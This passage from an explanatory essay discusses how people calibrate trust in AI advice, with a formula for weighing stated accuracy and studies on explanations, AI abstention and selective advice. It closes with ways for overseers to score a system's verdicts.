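believed accuracy = (κ × stated accuracy + number of correct results) / (κ + number of results).

Here κ is the weight the person gives the stated figure, measured in number of results. If the accounts reviewer had known that the system was 90% accurate and had counted this as 20 results, one failure would have lowered their estimate only to 86%. The chance of ever dropping the system would have fallen from one in three to about 0.1%. But if the system had actually been right only 60% of the time, the reviewer would have kept it for 22 to 25 tasks on average, instead of five at most. An overseer should therefore give a stated figure more weight when it comes from an independent test on similar work.

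The formula assumes that people use the figure sensibly, but they often don't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. Explanations didn't improve their accuracy further, as they scored 48.8% after reading them.

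Describing an AI's limits may help people a little in judging how far to trust it. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, after introductions that gave different information about the AI. Examples of the AI at its most and least confident had almost no effect on how well people's trust matched its performance. Showing that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the AI's answer helped on some measures, compared with showing no examples. Participants' judgement did not improve over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which assessments were right, so they had little to learn from.

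### An AI that gives advice less often

A system can also improve its record by giving no verdict when it is likely to be wrong. If the invoice system skipped the 20 hard invoices in every hundred, it would be right on 95% of the rest, and the chance that the reviewer eventually drops it would fall from 33.3% to 15.8%. A trial would take longer, though, because the reviewer would need 25 invoices to see 20 verdicts.

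Silence may also help because people get tired of advice they don't need. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a person whose attention to an AI falls each time it tells them something they already knew. The AI's advice was always right. In one simulated run, the person made 91% of decisions correctly when the AI chose when to give advice, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. Across longer tests with similar settings, selective advice beat constant advice by about three percentage points. The researchers had no data from real users.

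In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 455 people who made eight financial decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and it gave no advice on two of the decisions. All the advice was sound, and nobody received feedback.

| Group | Acceptance on the last two decisions after constant advice | Acceptance after the AI had sometimes stayed silent |
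|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves financial experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among non-experts could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses probably isn't. Experts who got constant advice accepted it less often as the session went on, although the AI never made a mistake. An expert overseer may therefore come to accept less of a good system's advice without seeing any bad outcome. If so, better information about the system's accuracy would not fully solve the problem.

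Two features of the experiment limit what an employer can conclude from it. The AI's silences were random, so a system that chose well when to stay silent might have a larger effect. On the two decisions where the AI stayed silent for one group, the group with constant advice got a recommendation, which was sometimes to swap one good option for another. Some of the experts may have reacted to that pointless advice rather than to how much advice they got.

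Deciding when to offer advice requires predicting when it will help. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes a system that learns how a particular person responds to advice and offers it only when it is likely to improve that person's decision. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, showing advice where it is expected to reduce people's errors most. In two user studies, people did at least as well when this rule determined which cases came with advice as when they chose the cases themselves, though the advantage varied with the task.

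Giacchetta and colleagues also found signs that people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they have asked for it. This is a problem for oversight because people who distrust a system won't ask for its advice. One solution would be to let overseers request advice, store the system's verdicts on all the other cases, and send overseers the scores for both sets of cases at the end of the month.
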